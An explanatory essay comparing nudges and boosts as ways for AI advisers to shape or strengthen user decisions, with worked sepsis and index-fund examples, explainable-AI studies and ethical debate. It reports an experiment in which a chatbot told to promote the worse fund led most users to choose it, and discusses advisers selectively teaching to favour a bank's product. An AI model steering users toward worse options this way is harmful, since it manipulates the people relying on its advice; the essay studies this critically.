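# Boosts and nudges as criteria for AI advice that builds decision skill

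## What nudges and boosts are

Nudges and boosts are two ways of improving people's decisions without forbidding anything or changing prices. A nudge changes how options appear so that more people end up with a particular one. A boost strengthens people's own ability to choose. Both terms come from research on public policy, where the usual subjects are pensions, diet and medical tests. More recently, researchers have applied them to AI advisers, which are AI systems that advise a user who then decides. Some advisers are specialised, such as the diagnostic software for doctors listed in *AI as IA* (2025), and others are general chatbots.

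The distinction has practical importance for AI. If an AI system does exactly what its user tells it to do, the results can be no better than the instructions, so a user with poor judgment about money will get a faithful execution of a bad plan. An adviser can improve the results by improving the user's judgment, but it can also do so by replacing that judgment. If it names an option and the user takes it, the real decision belongs to the adviser and whoever wrote its instructions.

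*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) describes an online experiment in which participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. Without advice, about 64% chose the better fund, according to the University of Bayreuth (2026). When a chatbot recommended that fund, about 87% chose it. When the researchers instructed the same chatbot to recommend the worse fund, only about 34% chose the better one, well below chance. The chatbot's instructions therefore determined the choice for at least half the participants. Presenting the chatbot as a bank's, with a financial interest in the outcome, made no measurable difference. People who follow advice whether it is good or bad haven't learned to tell funds apart. However, the experiment tested one choice between two made-up funds, and real savers may be more careful.

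Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, describes a dilemma: people who go without capable AI in a complicated world become ineffective, while people whose choices an outside system keeps framing stop governing themselves. He wants AI that asks users questions instead of steering them. *Self++* (2026) allows steering on the condition that the system marks every nudge as its own, ties it to goals the user has stated, and lets the user turn it down or off. Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*, worry that user and chatbot adapt to each other over many conversations, so that the questions narrow and the user's confidence grows without any new information. They propose giving users simple rules, such as stopping when they notice that they keep rephrasing the same question.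 All three papers are proposals, and none shows that its remedy works. They do show that people are already designing AI advisers around the distinction between nudges and boosts, so it matters what the two words mean.

### The definitions

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the word "nudge" famous with their 2008 book of that name. They use "choice architecture" to mean the way options are arranged, worded, ordered and preset. They define a nudge as any aspect of choice architecture that predictably changes behaviour without removing any options or significantly changing economic incentives. A nudge must also be easy and cheap to avoid. *Boosting* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2025) quotes this definition in full. Putting fruit at eye level is a nudge, but banning junk food isn't, because a ban removes an option.

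The standard example of a nudge is a default. An employer enrols new staff in a pension plan at a preset contribution rate, which they can change. *Nudge Versus Boost* (Grüne-Yanoff and Hertwig, 2016) cites a case in which 28% of employees given a 3% default ended up at that rate, and 49% of those given a 6% default ended up at 6%. Employees didn't have to learn anything about pensions for this to work. *Citizens Versus the Internet* says that nudging changes people's behaviour through the environment "without changing their minds".

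In *Nudging and Boosting* (2017), the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff gave the standard definition of boosts as interventions that target competences rather than immediate behaviour. A competence here is a skill, procedure or piece of knowledge that a person can apply to a decision. A boost may change the person's thinking, their surroundings, or both. Its purpose must be visible to the person, who can accept or decline the boost.

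A good everyday example of a boost is a bookkeeping rule for owners of tiny businesses who mix their takings with household cash. *Nudging and Boosting Financial Decisions* (Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff, 2019) describes a training programme in the Dominican Republic that skipped accounting theory and taught owners to keep business and household money in separate drawers. They move money between the drawers only with a written IOU. At the end of the month, they count what is in the business drawer, and that is their profit. An owner who has learned this rule can use it next year, in a different shop, without a trainer.

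The drawer rule also illustrates the kind of knowledge Herzog and Hertwig emphasize, which is knowing how to do something. Teaching people to look up what others say about a website before believing it gives them a procedure, while telling them to distrust what they read online gives them very little to act on.

### Two views of human judgment

Nudges and boosts come from two research traditions. Researchers in both trace their work to Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, which holds that people make decisions with limited time, information and computing power, but they disagree about how well people manage under those limits.

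The heuristics-and-biases tradition goes back to work by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in the early 1970s. Its researchers compare human judgments with the rules of logic and probability and record where they differ. For example, people rate the same ground beef more favourably when it is labelled 75% lean than when it is labelled 25% fat. If such errors are regular and hard to train away, a policymaker can use them. Inertia keeps people from joining a pension plan, for instance, so a policymaker can make enrolment automatic and the same inertia will keep them in.

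The simple heuristics tradition, which Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues developed in the 1990s, starts from the observation that rules of thumb often work. A heuristic ignores part of the available information, and in the right environment it can match or beat more elaborate methods. Grüne-Yanoff and Hertwig give the example of screening for depressed mood. Doctors commonly use a 21-item questionnaire with a weighted score. Jenny and colleagues replaced it with up to four yes-or-no questions in a fixed order, starting with whether the patient has cried more than usual in the past week. The first "no" ends the screening with a negative result, and only four "yes" answers flag the patient. On existing epidemiological data, the shorter screening did as well as two statistical models that used almost five times as much information. On this view, people decide well when their strategy suits the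 environment, so it makes sense to give them better strategies, or information in a form they can use.

Proponents of nudges and boosts disagree most about whether people can learn to avoid errors. Herzog and Hertwig argue that the pessimistic view comes largely from how the experiments were done. Heuristics-and-biases experiments typically give people a short written scenario, with little feedback and no chance to practise. Studies from the 1950s and 1960s let people practise with feedback, and a 1967 review of that work concluded that probability theory was a decent first approximation of how people make inferences. A serious objection from the nudge side is that experienced professionals in business, medicine and politics fall for the same illusions despite plenty of practice.

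Supporters of nudges and supporters of boosts would use the same finding differently. Sarfati and colleagues asked people in 1998 whether they would take a cancer test. When told that it cut the risk of death by about a third, 80% said they probably would. Only 53% did when the same benefit was described as a fall from about 3 deaths in 1,000 people to about 2. A policymaker who wants more people to take the test could nudge them with the first wording, exploiting their confusion about relative risk. A booster would use the second wording, or teach people to ask "a third of what?", and then accept whatever they decide.

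The two camps sometimes recommend the same policy. Both have found that defaults work, but heuristics-and-biases researchers tend to credit inertia, while simple-heuristics researchers think people take a default as a hint about what the employer or government recommends. If the second explanation is right, people learn something from the default, which makes it less clearly a nudge.

This comparison does not come from neutral researchers. Hertwig has worked in the simple heuristics tradition, as the 2016 paper discloses. That paper also defines nudges more narrowly than Thaler and Sunstein do, covering only interventions that exploit a documented cognitive shortcoming. Sunstein called a related definition imprecise. The narrower definition sharpens the contrast with boosts, partly because it excludes the nudges that most resemble them.

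### The seven dimensions

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff list seven dimensions on which the two approaches differ. The differences are easiest to follow by comparing a nudge and a boost with the same goal. The nudge is Save More Tomorrow, a pension scheme by Thaler and the economist Shlomo Benartzi, in which employees agree today to put part of their future pay rises into savings. The boost, a hypothetical one that Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff sketch, would teach people a rule of thumb, such as splitting money equally among the available funds. It would also help them feel connected to their older selves, for instance by showing them a picture of their own face, artificially aged.

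| Dimension | Save More Tomorrow (nudge) | Savings boost |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention target | Behaviour: how much employees save | Competence: how well they can plan their savings |
| Research roots | Heuristics-and-biases | Simple heuristics, plus research on motivation |
| Causal pathway | A sacrifice in the future is easier to accept than one today, and inertia then keeps people in the scheme | People apply a new rule and a stronger sense of their future needs |
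| Assumed mind | A fast automatic system makes errors that a slow deliberate system seldom corrects | Training can change how people think and motivate themselves |
| Reversibility | Saving should fall back when the scheme ends | Better saving should outlast the training |
| Ambition | Repair one costly mistake | Equip people for a whole domain, or several |
| Normative implications | May infringe autonomy and transparency | Needs the person's knowledge and cooperation |

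Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff say that whether their boost would raise savings more than the scheme does is an empirical question, and that an employer could offer both. Which of the two is morally better is a separate dispute that the last row doesn't settle.

They also concede that the seven dimensions are not all independent. Some are far more useful than others for judging a single piece of advice. Research roots and the assumed mind describe the theories that inspired an approach, which nobody can identify from a chatbot's reply. Target and causal pathway are more useful, but the same change to someone's surroundings can be a nudge or a boost. A canteen manager who moves the chocolate out of sight is nudging the customers. If a person learns how much placement matters and hides the chocolate at home, Herzog and Hertwig count that as a boost, which they call self-nudging, because the person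 now has a technique and decides when to use it.

Reversibility is the dimension best suited to measurement. If behaviour returns to what it was when the intervention is removed and everything else stays the same, the intervention was probably a nudge. If the change persists, it was more likely a boost. But a nudge that people meet every day can leave a routine behind, so that someone who ate for years in a rearranged canteen keeps picking the fruit after the canteen changes back. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff say that such a nudge has turned into a boost. This seems generous, because that habit is of little use when choosing from an unfamiliar restaurant menu. Measuring only whether behaviour persists can't distinguish a habit from a skill.

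### Short-term and long-term boosts

Boosts are either short-term, helping only while they are present, or long-term, leaving the person with a skill they can use later and in other situations without help.

Herzog and Hertwig illustrate nudges and boosts with a medical problem. In one clinic, 10% of walk-in patients have sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Of those with sepsis, 80% show a particular set of symptoms. Of those without it, 10% show the same symptoms. How likely is a walk-in patient with these symptoms to have sepsis?

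The textbook method is Bayes' theorem, which combines the three percentages: (0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 0.08 / 0.17, or about 47%. Most people find this hard, but it gets much easier with natural frequencies, which are counts of cases. Out of 100 patients, 10 have sepsis, and 8 of those show the symptoms. The other 90 don't have sepsis, but 9 of them show the symptoms anyway. So 8 of the 17 patients with symptoms have sepsis, which is about 47%.

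A health authority or an AI adviser that does this conversion and displays the counts gives the doctor a short-term boost. The doctor reasons correctly about this patient but gets no practice in converting the percentages for the next one. A long-term boost would teach the doctor to do the conversion. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer built a computer tutorial to teach this in 2001, and found no drop in performance after 15 weeks.

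The columns in the table of seven dimensions cover less than their short titles suggest. The 2017 version compares only non-educative nudges, which work without informing anyone, with long-term boosts, and Herzog and Hertwig kept that restriction in their 2025 review. The table leaves out short-term boosts and educative nudges (such as warnings and reminders), which fall between those two extremes and, according to Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff, "largely overlap".

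Other researchers distinguish boosts from nudges differently. *Tutorial. A Behavioral Analysis of Rationality, Nudging, and Boosting* treats boosts and educative nudges as the same thing. *Functional Mechanisms of Health Behavior Change Techniques* uses "boost" only for long-term boosts and puts changes to a person's surroundings in a separate class. *Suggestive answers strategy in human-chatbot interaction* divides ways of supporting users' decisions into nudging and boosting. Its nudging category includes a search engine that adds thought-provoking queries to its suggestions to make people more critical, though one could easily argue that this is a boost.

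Much of what AI advisers produce falls between nudges and boosts. A chatbot that gives a patient the risks of two treatments in plain counts, on a single occasion, neither presets an option nor teaches a lasting skill, so this kind of help doesn't fit any column in the table.

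## How to tell whether advice steers or teaches

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff drew up their seven dimensions to compare whole policies, which makes them clumsy for judging a single reply from a chatbot. Five questions, in this order, get a designer most of the way:

1. Does the reply name an option to take?
2. Does it aim at the choice in front of the user, or at a skill?
3. Could it work without the user noticing?
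4. Does it need the user's cooperation?
5. Would the user, without the adviser, decide the next case better than before?

The first check is whether the reply names an option to choose, because this is the easiest to see. A reply that does so nearly always steers. Not naming one is much weaker evidence that a reply doesn't steer, because an adviser can push people hard in other ways, such as putting one option at the top of a list or describing only the risks of the other.

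A user may fully understand a reply and still pick the option its designer hoped they would avoid. If the designer would count that as a failure, the reply aims to steer the choice. In Herzog and Hertwig's view, a booster leaves that choice to the user, so teaching the skill counts as a success even if the user then changes nothing.

A nudge can work on people who notice it, without their cooperation. A shopper in a supermarket queue can see why the chocolate is next to the till and still buy some. Learning a skill does require cooperation, because it takes attention and effort that the user can refuse to give.

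To find out whether advice has prepared the user to do better on the next case, someone has to watch the user decide one without the adviser. Reading the reply isn't enough, because an exercise can look exactly like teaching and leave the user no wiser. The new case has to differ from the old one, since the user could get the same case right again by memorising the answer.

### One request, five replies

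The clinician from the sepsis problem might ask an AI adviser whether a patient with a high fever, chills and skin lesions has sepsis. With the earlier figures (10%, 80% and 10%), 8 of every 17 patients with these symptoms (47%) have sepsis. The tempting wrong answer is 80%, which is the chance that a patient with sepsis has these symptoms.

The adviser could simply recommend treating the patient for sepsis. This may well be good advice, but the decision depends on more than the 47% probability of sepsis. If the clinician treats all 17 patients with the symptoms, 8 get a treatment they need and 9 get one they don't. Treating them is right if missing one case of sepsis is more than 9/8 times as bad as treating one patient unnecessarily. Most doctors would surely think it is, but the adviser has made that comparison for the clinician and left it out of the reply. Miller (2023), in *Explainable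 AI is dead, long live explainable AI!*, describes how people mishandle recommendations by either ignoring them out of distrust or following them blindly even when they are wrong. A bare recommendation leaves the clinician little choice but to do one or the other, because it contains nothing to check.

Alternatively, the adviser could open the order form with sepsis treatment already ticked. This is a non-educative nudge. It gives no reasons, and it works best on a clinician who is too tired to check the form. The clinician can untick the box with one click, so they are still free to choose, at least formally.

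A third possibility is an educative nudge, such as a warning that 80% is not the chance that this patient has sepsis and that most walk-in patients don't have it. The warning lowers the clinician's estimate but doesn't show how far to lower it. A clinician who overcorrects might settle on 10%, the rate among all walk-in patients, and send home someone with a nearly even chance of sepsis. Knowledge without a procedure can still help. Herzog and Hertwig point out that learning the common but little-known symptoms of a heart attack can be enough to save a life. Here, the clinician may at least remember to watch for the same mistake next time.

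The adviser could also draw a natural-frequency tree diagram that splits 100 patients by whether they have sepsis, and then by whether they show the symptoms. The adviser highlights the 8 patients with both sepsis and the symptoms and the 9 with only the symptoms. The clinician then works out the chance of sepsis given the symptoms and decides whether to treat. The diagram is a short-term boost. It does not specify a treatment, and it is equally useful to a clinician who leans towards treating and one who would rather wait.

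Finally, the adviser could turn the request into a guided exercise. It walks the clinician through turning the percentages into counts, then sets a new case and gives no help. Suppose that only 2% of walk-in patients at another clinic have sepsis, while the figures for the symptoms are still 80% and 10%. The clinician takes 1,000 patients instead of 100 to keep the counts whole. Of these, 20 have sepsis, and 16 of them show the symptoms. Of the other 980, 98 show them. The chance that a patient with the symptoms has sepsis is therefore 16/114, or 14%. A clinician who had only memorised that these symptoms mean sepsis about half the time would overestimate the chance by a factor of more than three. One who gets 14% has learned the method, though the exercise doesn't show whether they will remember it later.

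| Reply | Names an option? | Aims at | Could work unnoticed? | Needs cooperation? | Next case better, unaided? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Yes | This choice | No | Hardly | Unlikely | Open steering |
| Preselected treatment | Yes, without words | This choice | Yes | No | Unlikely | Non-educative nudge |
| Warning about the 80% | No | This estimate | No | Reading | Slightly, perhaps | Educative nudge |
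| Tree diagram | No | Understanding this case | Partly | Reading and a little reasoning | Unlikely after one use | Short-term boost |
| Guided exercise | No | A skill | No | Yes, throughout | Yes, if it worked | Long-term boost |

Real chatbots usually combine these kinds of advice. A single answer can open with a recommendation, add a warning and finish with an explanation. Users can stop reading after the first line, so if the recommendation comes first, they may never read the rest. A designer who wants users to learn from the tree diagram should put it first or leave out the recommendation.

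The right-hand columns also depend on the user. A statistician learns nothing from the exercise, and a clinician who sees the tree every day for a month may well learn the method without a lesson. The reply in the bottom row is not always the best one. Because sepsis is dangerous, a system that made the clinician do an exercise while the patient waited would be badly designed.

### Educative nudges and short-term boosts

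The warning and the tree diagram get similar answers in the table, and most arguments about labels start with this similarity. Sunstein's educative nudges include warnings, reminders and disclosures of information. Herzog and Hertwig call them a minimalist interpretation of informing citizens. Franklin (2022), in *The Influence of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, says disclosure should improve decisions because it reduces uncertainty, spares people the facts they don't need, and makes the relevant ones stand out.

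All three reasons apply just as well to the tree. Like a warning, it works by informing, needs a reader who pays attention, and mostly stops helping when it disappears from the screen, which is why the two categories overlap.

Franklin says that an educative nudge guides people towards a decision, while a boost makes them more skilled and assumes that they will then choose well. This distinction is sensible but hard to apply, because making some facts stand out is already a kind of guidance. In 1995, for instance, the UK Committee on Safety of Medicines stated that a new generation of contraceptive pills would double the risk of thrombosis. Many women stopped taking the pill, and Herzog and Hertwig cite an estimate of 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales the following year. In absolute terms, the risk had risen from about 1 in 7,000 women to about 2 in 7,000. Both wordings describe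 the same increase, but "double" gave women little except a reason to be afraid, whereas with the counts they could have weighed the added risk against the risks of an unwanted pregnancy.

A practical check is whether the adviser would display the same thing if its owner wanted the opposite choice. The tree passes because it contains everything needed to argue for either choice. An adviser fails if it says only that 80% of sepsis patients have these symptoms and leaves out the other two figures. The statement is true, but showing it alone makes sense only if someone wants the clinician to treat.

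The tree isn't perfectly transparent, though, which is why the table has "partly" for it. Herzog and Hertwig argue that people can't fail to notice boosts, because boosts need their attention and cooperation. This is clearly right for an exercise. But a patient who reads a leaflet full of counts will seldom notice that somebody chose counts over percentages, or that percentages would have left a different impression.

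### Nudge plus and self-nudging

Some interventions deliberately combine features of both approaches. In a nudge plus, the designer tells people about the nudge and encourages them to think about it. In the clinic, the form would still open with sepsis treatment ticked, but a note beside the box would include the reason and a question about whether the treatment suits this patient. The clinician would then be aware of the default and invited to disagree with it.

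Herzog and Hertwig consider nudge plus promising, partly because it did well in an experiment on food orders. They also like that it moves nudging closer to the economist Amartya Sen's standard that people should be able to subject their choices to reasoned scrutiny. But prompting clinicians to reflect doesn't teach them anything about sepsis or how to do the calculation. A conscientious clinician who can't do it might reflect on the ticked box, conclude that 80% is a high number, and leave the box ticked.

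In self-nudging, which Reijula and Hertwig proposed in 2022, people set up nudges for themselves. Hiding the chocolate at home was one example, and *Citizens Versus the Internet* gives another involving phones. Notifications that arrive at unpredictable times can make checking the phone a powerful habit. A user who understands this can limit notifications to set times of day, which makes the rewards predictable and should weaken the habit. The setting then works like any other nudge, but the user can later apply the same idea to email or a news app.

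A phone app called one sec is built on this idea. Users list the apps and websites they want to use less. Whenever they try to open one, the app interrupts them for a few seconds, or longer if they prefer, and then lets them decide whether to continue. Herzog and Hertwig report a study by Grüning and colleagues in which this reduced the number of times users actually opened the target apps by 57% after six weeks. Users also reported being more satisfied with their social media use.

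This is a big effect for such a small obstacle, but it isn't evidence of a skill. The pause causes the effect, and the number describes only people who have the pause switched on. People who install such an app have usually already decided to cut down, so the effect could be much smaller if a school or an employer installed it for them. Deleting the app would show whether people had learned a skill. If they went straight back to their old habits, one sec would have been a nudge they had chosen for themselves, which is better than one they hadn't chosen, but they would still need the app.

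In the trial reported in *Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well‐being outcomes*, users of the Wellspent app choose the apps that cause them problems, set a time budget (such as 30 minutes a day), and decide how often they want a prompt. They also identify their "danger zones", such as scrolling before bedtime, and pick activities they would rather do instead. When they exceed the interval they set, a full-screen message shows the time spent and suggests a substitute. Choosing these settings might teach people something, since they have to work out when they lose track of time. But the app supplies the questions, so users don't have to think of them on their own.

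An AI adviser could offer similar controls. A clinician who tends to rely too heavily on the first number they see could set the adviser to withhold its estimate until they have entered their own. The hospital could impose the same delay on everyone. That might help just as much, but the clinicians wouldn't learn anything about managing their own judgment.

### AI explanations as nudges or boosts

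In the sepsis example, the adviser works from three percentages that anyone can check. Many AI advisers rely on models so complex that nobody can follow how they reach a prediction. Explainable AI is the field that tries to make such models understandable. Franklin sorts four kinds of explanation by whether they resemble nudges or boosts. The examples below are for an imaginary model that predicts sepsis.

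| Explanation | What it covers | Example | Franklin's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | Which inputs mattered for one prediction | The skin lesions raised this patient's score most | Nudge |
| Concept-based | The prediction in terms of ideas people already use | This patient fits the pattern of a spreading infection | Nudge |
| Global | Which inputs matter to the model overall | Across all patients, skin lesions count for more than chills | Boost |
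| Counterfactual | What would have changed the prediction | Without the skin lesions, the score would have been low | Boost |

Franklin classes local and concept-based explanations as disclosure, and so as educative nudges, because they provide a small amount of information just when the user has to decide whether to trust the AI. Global explanations may teach people which factors matter in a field, and counterfactual ones may train them to recognise when the AI is likely to be wrong. Franklin words this cautiously and has no data. He proposes a test in which doctors diagnose pneumonia from X-rays with different kinds of AI help, then return two weeks later to do it without any. He would take it as a sign of learning if they did as well as before, but that isn't quite enough, because a doctor who ignored the AI completely would do equally well both times.

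The table's sorting into boosts and nudges is shaky. The counterfactual concerns a single patient, as does the local explanation. A clinician who read either kind once might take it as a reason to go along with the advice, but might start to see how the model works after reading it for a hundred patients. Concept-based explanations are also hard to class as nudges. *Choose Wisely*, by Förster, Schröppel and colleagues, uses them to help people reflect on educational decisions, with the concepts as a "shared language" between the AI and its users.

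An explanation can direct people's attention to the features of a task that matter and indicate how the AI uses those features to predict the outcome. In principle, people could then learn to make the prediction themselves. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) presents this idea and cites in support Herzog and Franklin's *Boosting Human Competences With Interpretable and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (*Decision*, 2024).

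Most of the experiments test how people do while they have the AI's help, which is easier to measure. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance*, found that factory workers and radiologists did better with an explainable AI than with one that gave no explanations. That is useful for a factory or a hospital to know, but both groups would have improved in the same way if the explanations had taught them nothing and merely persuaded them at the right moments.

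Explanations can also persuade people at the wrong moments. In *Unveiling the Hidden Layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) had 200 people do a price classification task with an AI's support and varied whether they saw local explanations. The explanations increased people's reliance on the AI more readily than they corrected their beliefs. This fits Franklin's comparison of local explanations with nudges, although the evidence comes from one online experiment on one task.

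*Knowing (Not) to Know* (von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues, 2025) reports a result closer to a boost. In two experiments, domain experts could delegate tasks to an AI. Explanations of how the AI made its predictions gave them a more accurate idea of their own ability, and they then delegated more often and more effectively. This happened mainly when the explanation revealed that the AI's logic differed from their own, which made them less overconfident. Knowing one's limits is a competence, but a different one from being able to do the task, so a clinician could become excellent at passing sepsis cases to an AI and still be unable to calculate the 47%.

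Berger and colleagues re-analysed 74 studies that compared people, AI systems and the two together, to find when the combination beats whichever does better alone. They measured this "synergy" with Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. When people got explanations but never learned the correct answers, synergy was −0.31 (95% credible interval −0.48 to −0.11), so the combination did clearly worse than the better of the two alone. When people also learned the correct answer after each case, synergy was 0.30, but the interval included zero (−0.18 to 0.48). The estimated difference between the two conditions was 0.60 (0 to 0.94).

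Berger and colleagues think that feedback lets people learn when to trust the AI, and that people who get explanations without feedback can't check whether they should trust it. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback, and none experimentally varied it, so the studies with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. Herzog and Hertwig are both co-authors, and the conclusion suits their approach. Synergy also isn't the same as skill, since a person can raise it just by learning when to leave the decision to the AI. Even so, the practical advice is easy to follow. If a hospital's AI adviser explains its sepsis predictions, it should also tell clinicians, days later, which of those patients turned out to have sepsis.

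A more direct approach is to use a model that people can follow without an explanation. Herzog and Hertwig describe a decision tree that uses at most four yes-or-no questions about a bank's finances to identify banks in danger of failing. It flagged 82% of the banks that failed in the 2008 financial crisis and correctly cleared 50% of those that survived. A more complex statistical model performed about the same. In another example, machine learning produced a six-item checklist for hospital patients, which people can apply by hand without further help from the AI. It predicts readmission within 30 days if at least three items apply. Its error rate was 34%, compared with 33% for a regression model and 37% for a black-box model.

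Becker, Skirzyński and colleagues (2022) developed an algorithm that generates decision aids and translates them into step-by-step instructions. In an experiment, these instructions significantly improved how people planned a road trip and chose a mortgage. Instructions that someone has to keep consulting are a short-term boost. They become a long-term boost if the person can choose the next mortgage well without them.

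## Whether teaching is always the more respectful choice

Supporters of boosts often claim that boosts respect people's autonomy better than nudges do. Suppose a saver asks an AI adviser which of two index funds to use, and both track the same index. Fund A charges 2 units on every payment and 9% of the final value, while fund B charges 6 units and 3%. Greubel and colleagues used these fees in the Bayreuth fund experiment.

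The adviser could nudge the saver by preselecting fund B. It could also teach a rule of thumb that Greubel and colleagues mention, which is to turn the charge per payment into a percentage of the payment, add the percentage fee, and pick the fund with the lower total. For a payment of 100, fund A comes to 2% + 9% = 11% and fund B to 6% + 3% = 9%, so B is better. For a payment of 45, A is better, at about 13% compared with about 16% for B.

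Savers who learn the rule can see what the adviser is doing, and they can refuse, because teaching requires their cooperation. The rule also works for savers the adviser has misjudged. Preselecting fund B leaves everyone who keeps it and pays in less than about 67 units worse off than the other fund would, whereas savers can use the rule to choose the better of these two funds for any payment.

Boosts also seem to suit Amartya Sen's standard of reasoned scrutiny. A saver who knows the rule can check a recommendation against it, which someone facing a pre-ticked box can't easily do. But Sen wants people to scrutinise their goals and values as well as their actions, and the rule doesn't help anyone decide whether to invest.

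Hertwig, Michie and colleagues (2025), in *Moving from nudging to boosting*, base the ethical case for boosting on agency. They argue that people can't be free unless someone cultivates their ability to act for themselves, and that many nudges leave people unaware of how their behaviour is changing. They add that such nudges may wear off, backfire or damage trust. Because some nudges do last, the ethical argument can't depend on these practical objections.

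### Sunstein's defence of nudges

Sunstein's main reply is that nudges are unavoidable. In a passage Koralus quotes from *The Ethics of Influence* (2016), Sunstein says that it is pointless to wish them away and that many are ethically defensible or even obligatory. He considers others unacceptable, usually because they have illicit aims, such as keeping a government in power. He also says that officials owe people transparency and should avoid manipulating them.

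Koralus disputes that nudges are unavoidable. He argues that people make many choices much the same way however the options are worded. He also compares unplanned choice situations to old cities, whose streets developed gradually without an urban planner. This is a good point about society, but it applies less to an AI adviser, because its replies have to put something first, and the company that trained it and wrote its instructions has influenced what comes first.

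Sunstein can also point to educative nudges, such as warnings about fees. A warning is as visible as a lesson and even easier to ignore, so complaints about hidden influence hardly apply to it. The autonomy argument therefore clearly favors boosts over defaults, but only slightly favors them over warnings and reminders.

In American surveys from 2016, Sunstein found that most people preferred educative nudges to non-educative ones in several areas of policy, but that many switched when he asked them to assume that the non-educative nudge worked much better. Wide approval of a nudge makes it harder to argue that every default insults the people who encounter it, but it doesn't prove that the nudge respects them, since people may approve of it without much thought.

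### Does the type of intervention decide?

Andrew Sims and Thomas Müller argued in 2019 that the distinction between nudges and boosts makes no normative difference. Whether an intervention is liberal depends on its details, not on which type it belongs to. For instance, an employer could make staff pass a finance course before they can join the pension plan. The course would teach a skill, but it would restrict staff more than a default contribution rate they can change in a minute.

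Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff could answer that a compulsory course isn't a boost, because people must be able to decline a boost. This saves their claim, but someone would then have to check whether the course respects autonomy before calling it a boost, so the label would give no further evidence that it does.

A better reply is to treat the difference between boosts and nudges as a tendency. Even staff on the compulsory course can sit at the back and learn nothing. Because lessons need more cooperation than defaults, a designer with bad intentions has less power over people who are being taught. This is a sensible reason to prefer boosts when little is known about the designer, but it isn't enough to decide a particular case.

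The same intervention can be a boost for one person and a nudge for another. Hertwig and colleagues count longer family meals as a boost, because parents learn to arrange mealtimes better. In a trial by Dallacker and colleagues, children ate more fruit and vegetables when meals were about 50% longer. In *The ethics of boost*, the philosopher Luc Bovens (2025) points out that only the parents have gained a competence and that the children are being nudged. He also notes that the children drank more sugary drinks, which promoters of longer meals tend not to mention.

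Bovens then asks why self-nudging should count as a boost when authorised nudging by others does not. A man who hides his own chocolate is using his weaknesses to his advantage, and so is a man who asks his wife to hide it. People can also choose an employer whose canteen steers them towards salad, or elect a government that steers them in similar ways. If these people have all agreed to be steered, Bovens sees no reason to treat the government's nudges as an affront to autonomy.

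Bovens's argument is weakest where it moves from the wife to the government, because the husband can withdraw his consent, while a voter on the losing side never gave it. Bovens would protect such voters by requiring nudges to be transparent and easy to resist. He is right, though, that consent can make a nudge respectful even if it teaches nothing. An AI adviser does not wrong a user by preselecting the cheapest fund every year at their request, even though the user learns no skill.

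### Choosing what to teach

An AI adviser can't teach everything, and it can steer people by choosing what to teach. Suppose a bank earns more from fund B. Its adviser could teach savers always to compare management fees, which are the fees on the final value. This skill is often useful, but here it favors fund B whatever the saver pays in. A competing bank that sells fund A could teach savers to compare the charges on each payment. Both lessons are open and voluntary, and both banks could honestly say that their customers now know more about fees.

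Following only part of a rule can lead to worse choices than guessing. In the Bayreuth experiment, only 28% of the participants who got no advice and should have picked fund A did so, far fewer than if they had tossed a coin. Greubel and colleagues suggest that many relied on the familiar habit of minimising the management fee.

The choice of what to teach is also hard for well-meaning advisers. Bovens describes an infographic by Mike Pearson that shows the effects of breast cancer screening for 200 women. Four of them die of breast cancer without screening, compared with three if they are screened. Screening also leads three women to be treated for a cancer that would never have threatened them. The UK's National Health Service (NHS) declined to publish the infographic, though its own leaflet gives the same figures in words: one life saved and three women treated needlessly for every 200.

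The infographic adds that of the 12 women who survive after screening detects their cancer, 11 would have survived without screening. Bovens suspects that the NHS feared this figure would discourage women from attending. Screening saves about 1,300 lives a year, so more women would die if fewer attended. He concludes that a health service may sometimes want to "boost a bit less to save a few more lives".

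Bovens doesn't offer evidence that this was the NHS's reason, or that the infographic would have kept women away. If it had kept them away, that could also be because they understood the trade-off and disagreed with the NHS. But the example weakens the claim that boosts are automatically more respectful. Both documents use counts rather than percentages, so both are boosts by the usual standard, but calling them boosts doesn't help settle the moral question of how much to tell people.

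Personalisation makes selective teaching harder to detect. Koralus argues that when an AI nudges every person differently, people lack the shared experience they would need to object together. The same is true of personalised lessons. Everyone can read and criticise the same leaflet, but if a chatbot teaches one saver about management fees and another about the value of patience, each sees only a reasonable lesson. Users can't compare the thousands of conversations needed to find a pattern.

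### Explanations that promote the worse option

The Bayreuth experiment is the best evidence here of how easily a helpful-sounding adviser can steer people. Greubel and colleagues ran it online in April and May 2026, with a final sample of 3,700 participants, some of whom played advisers or banks. Each saver decided how much of an income of 100 units to invest in each of six periods before seeing the fees and choosing between funds A and B. The index's rises and falls affected both funds in the same proportion, so one fund was always better for the amount the saver had chosen.

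Some savers got no advice. Others chatted with GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, or with a human adviser who had to promote a randomly chosen fund and earned a commission if the saver chose it. Without advice, 63.7% of savers chose the better fund. The table shows how many did so with advice.

| Adviser | Promotes the better fund | Promotes the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
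| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Human without training | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The comparison with professionals was an exploratory addition with only 200 savers, and the chatbot's lead over the professionals was mostly too small to be reliable. Its lead over untrained humans was clear in both directions.

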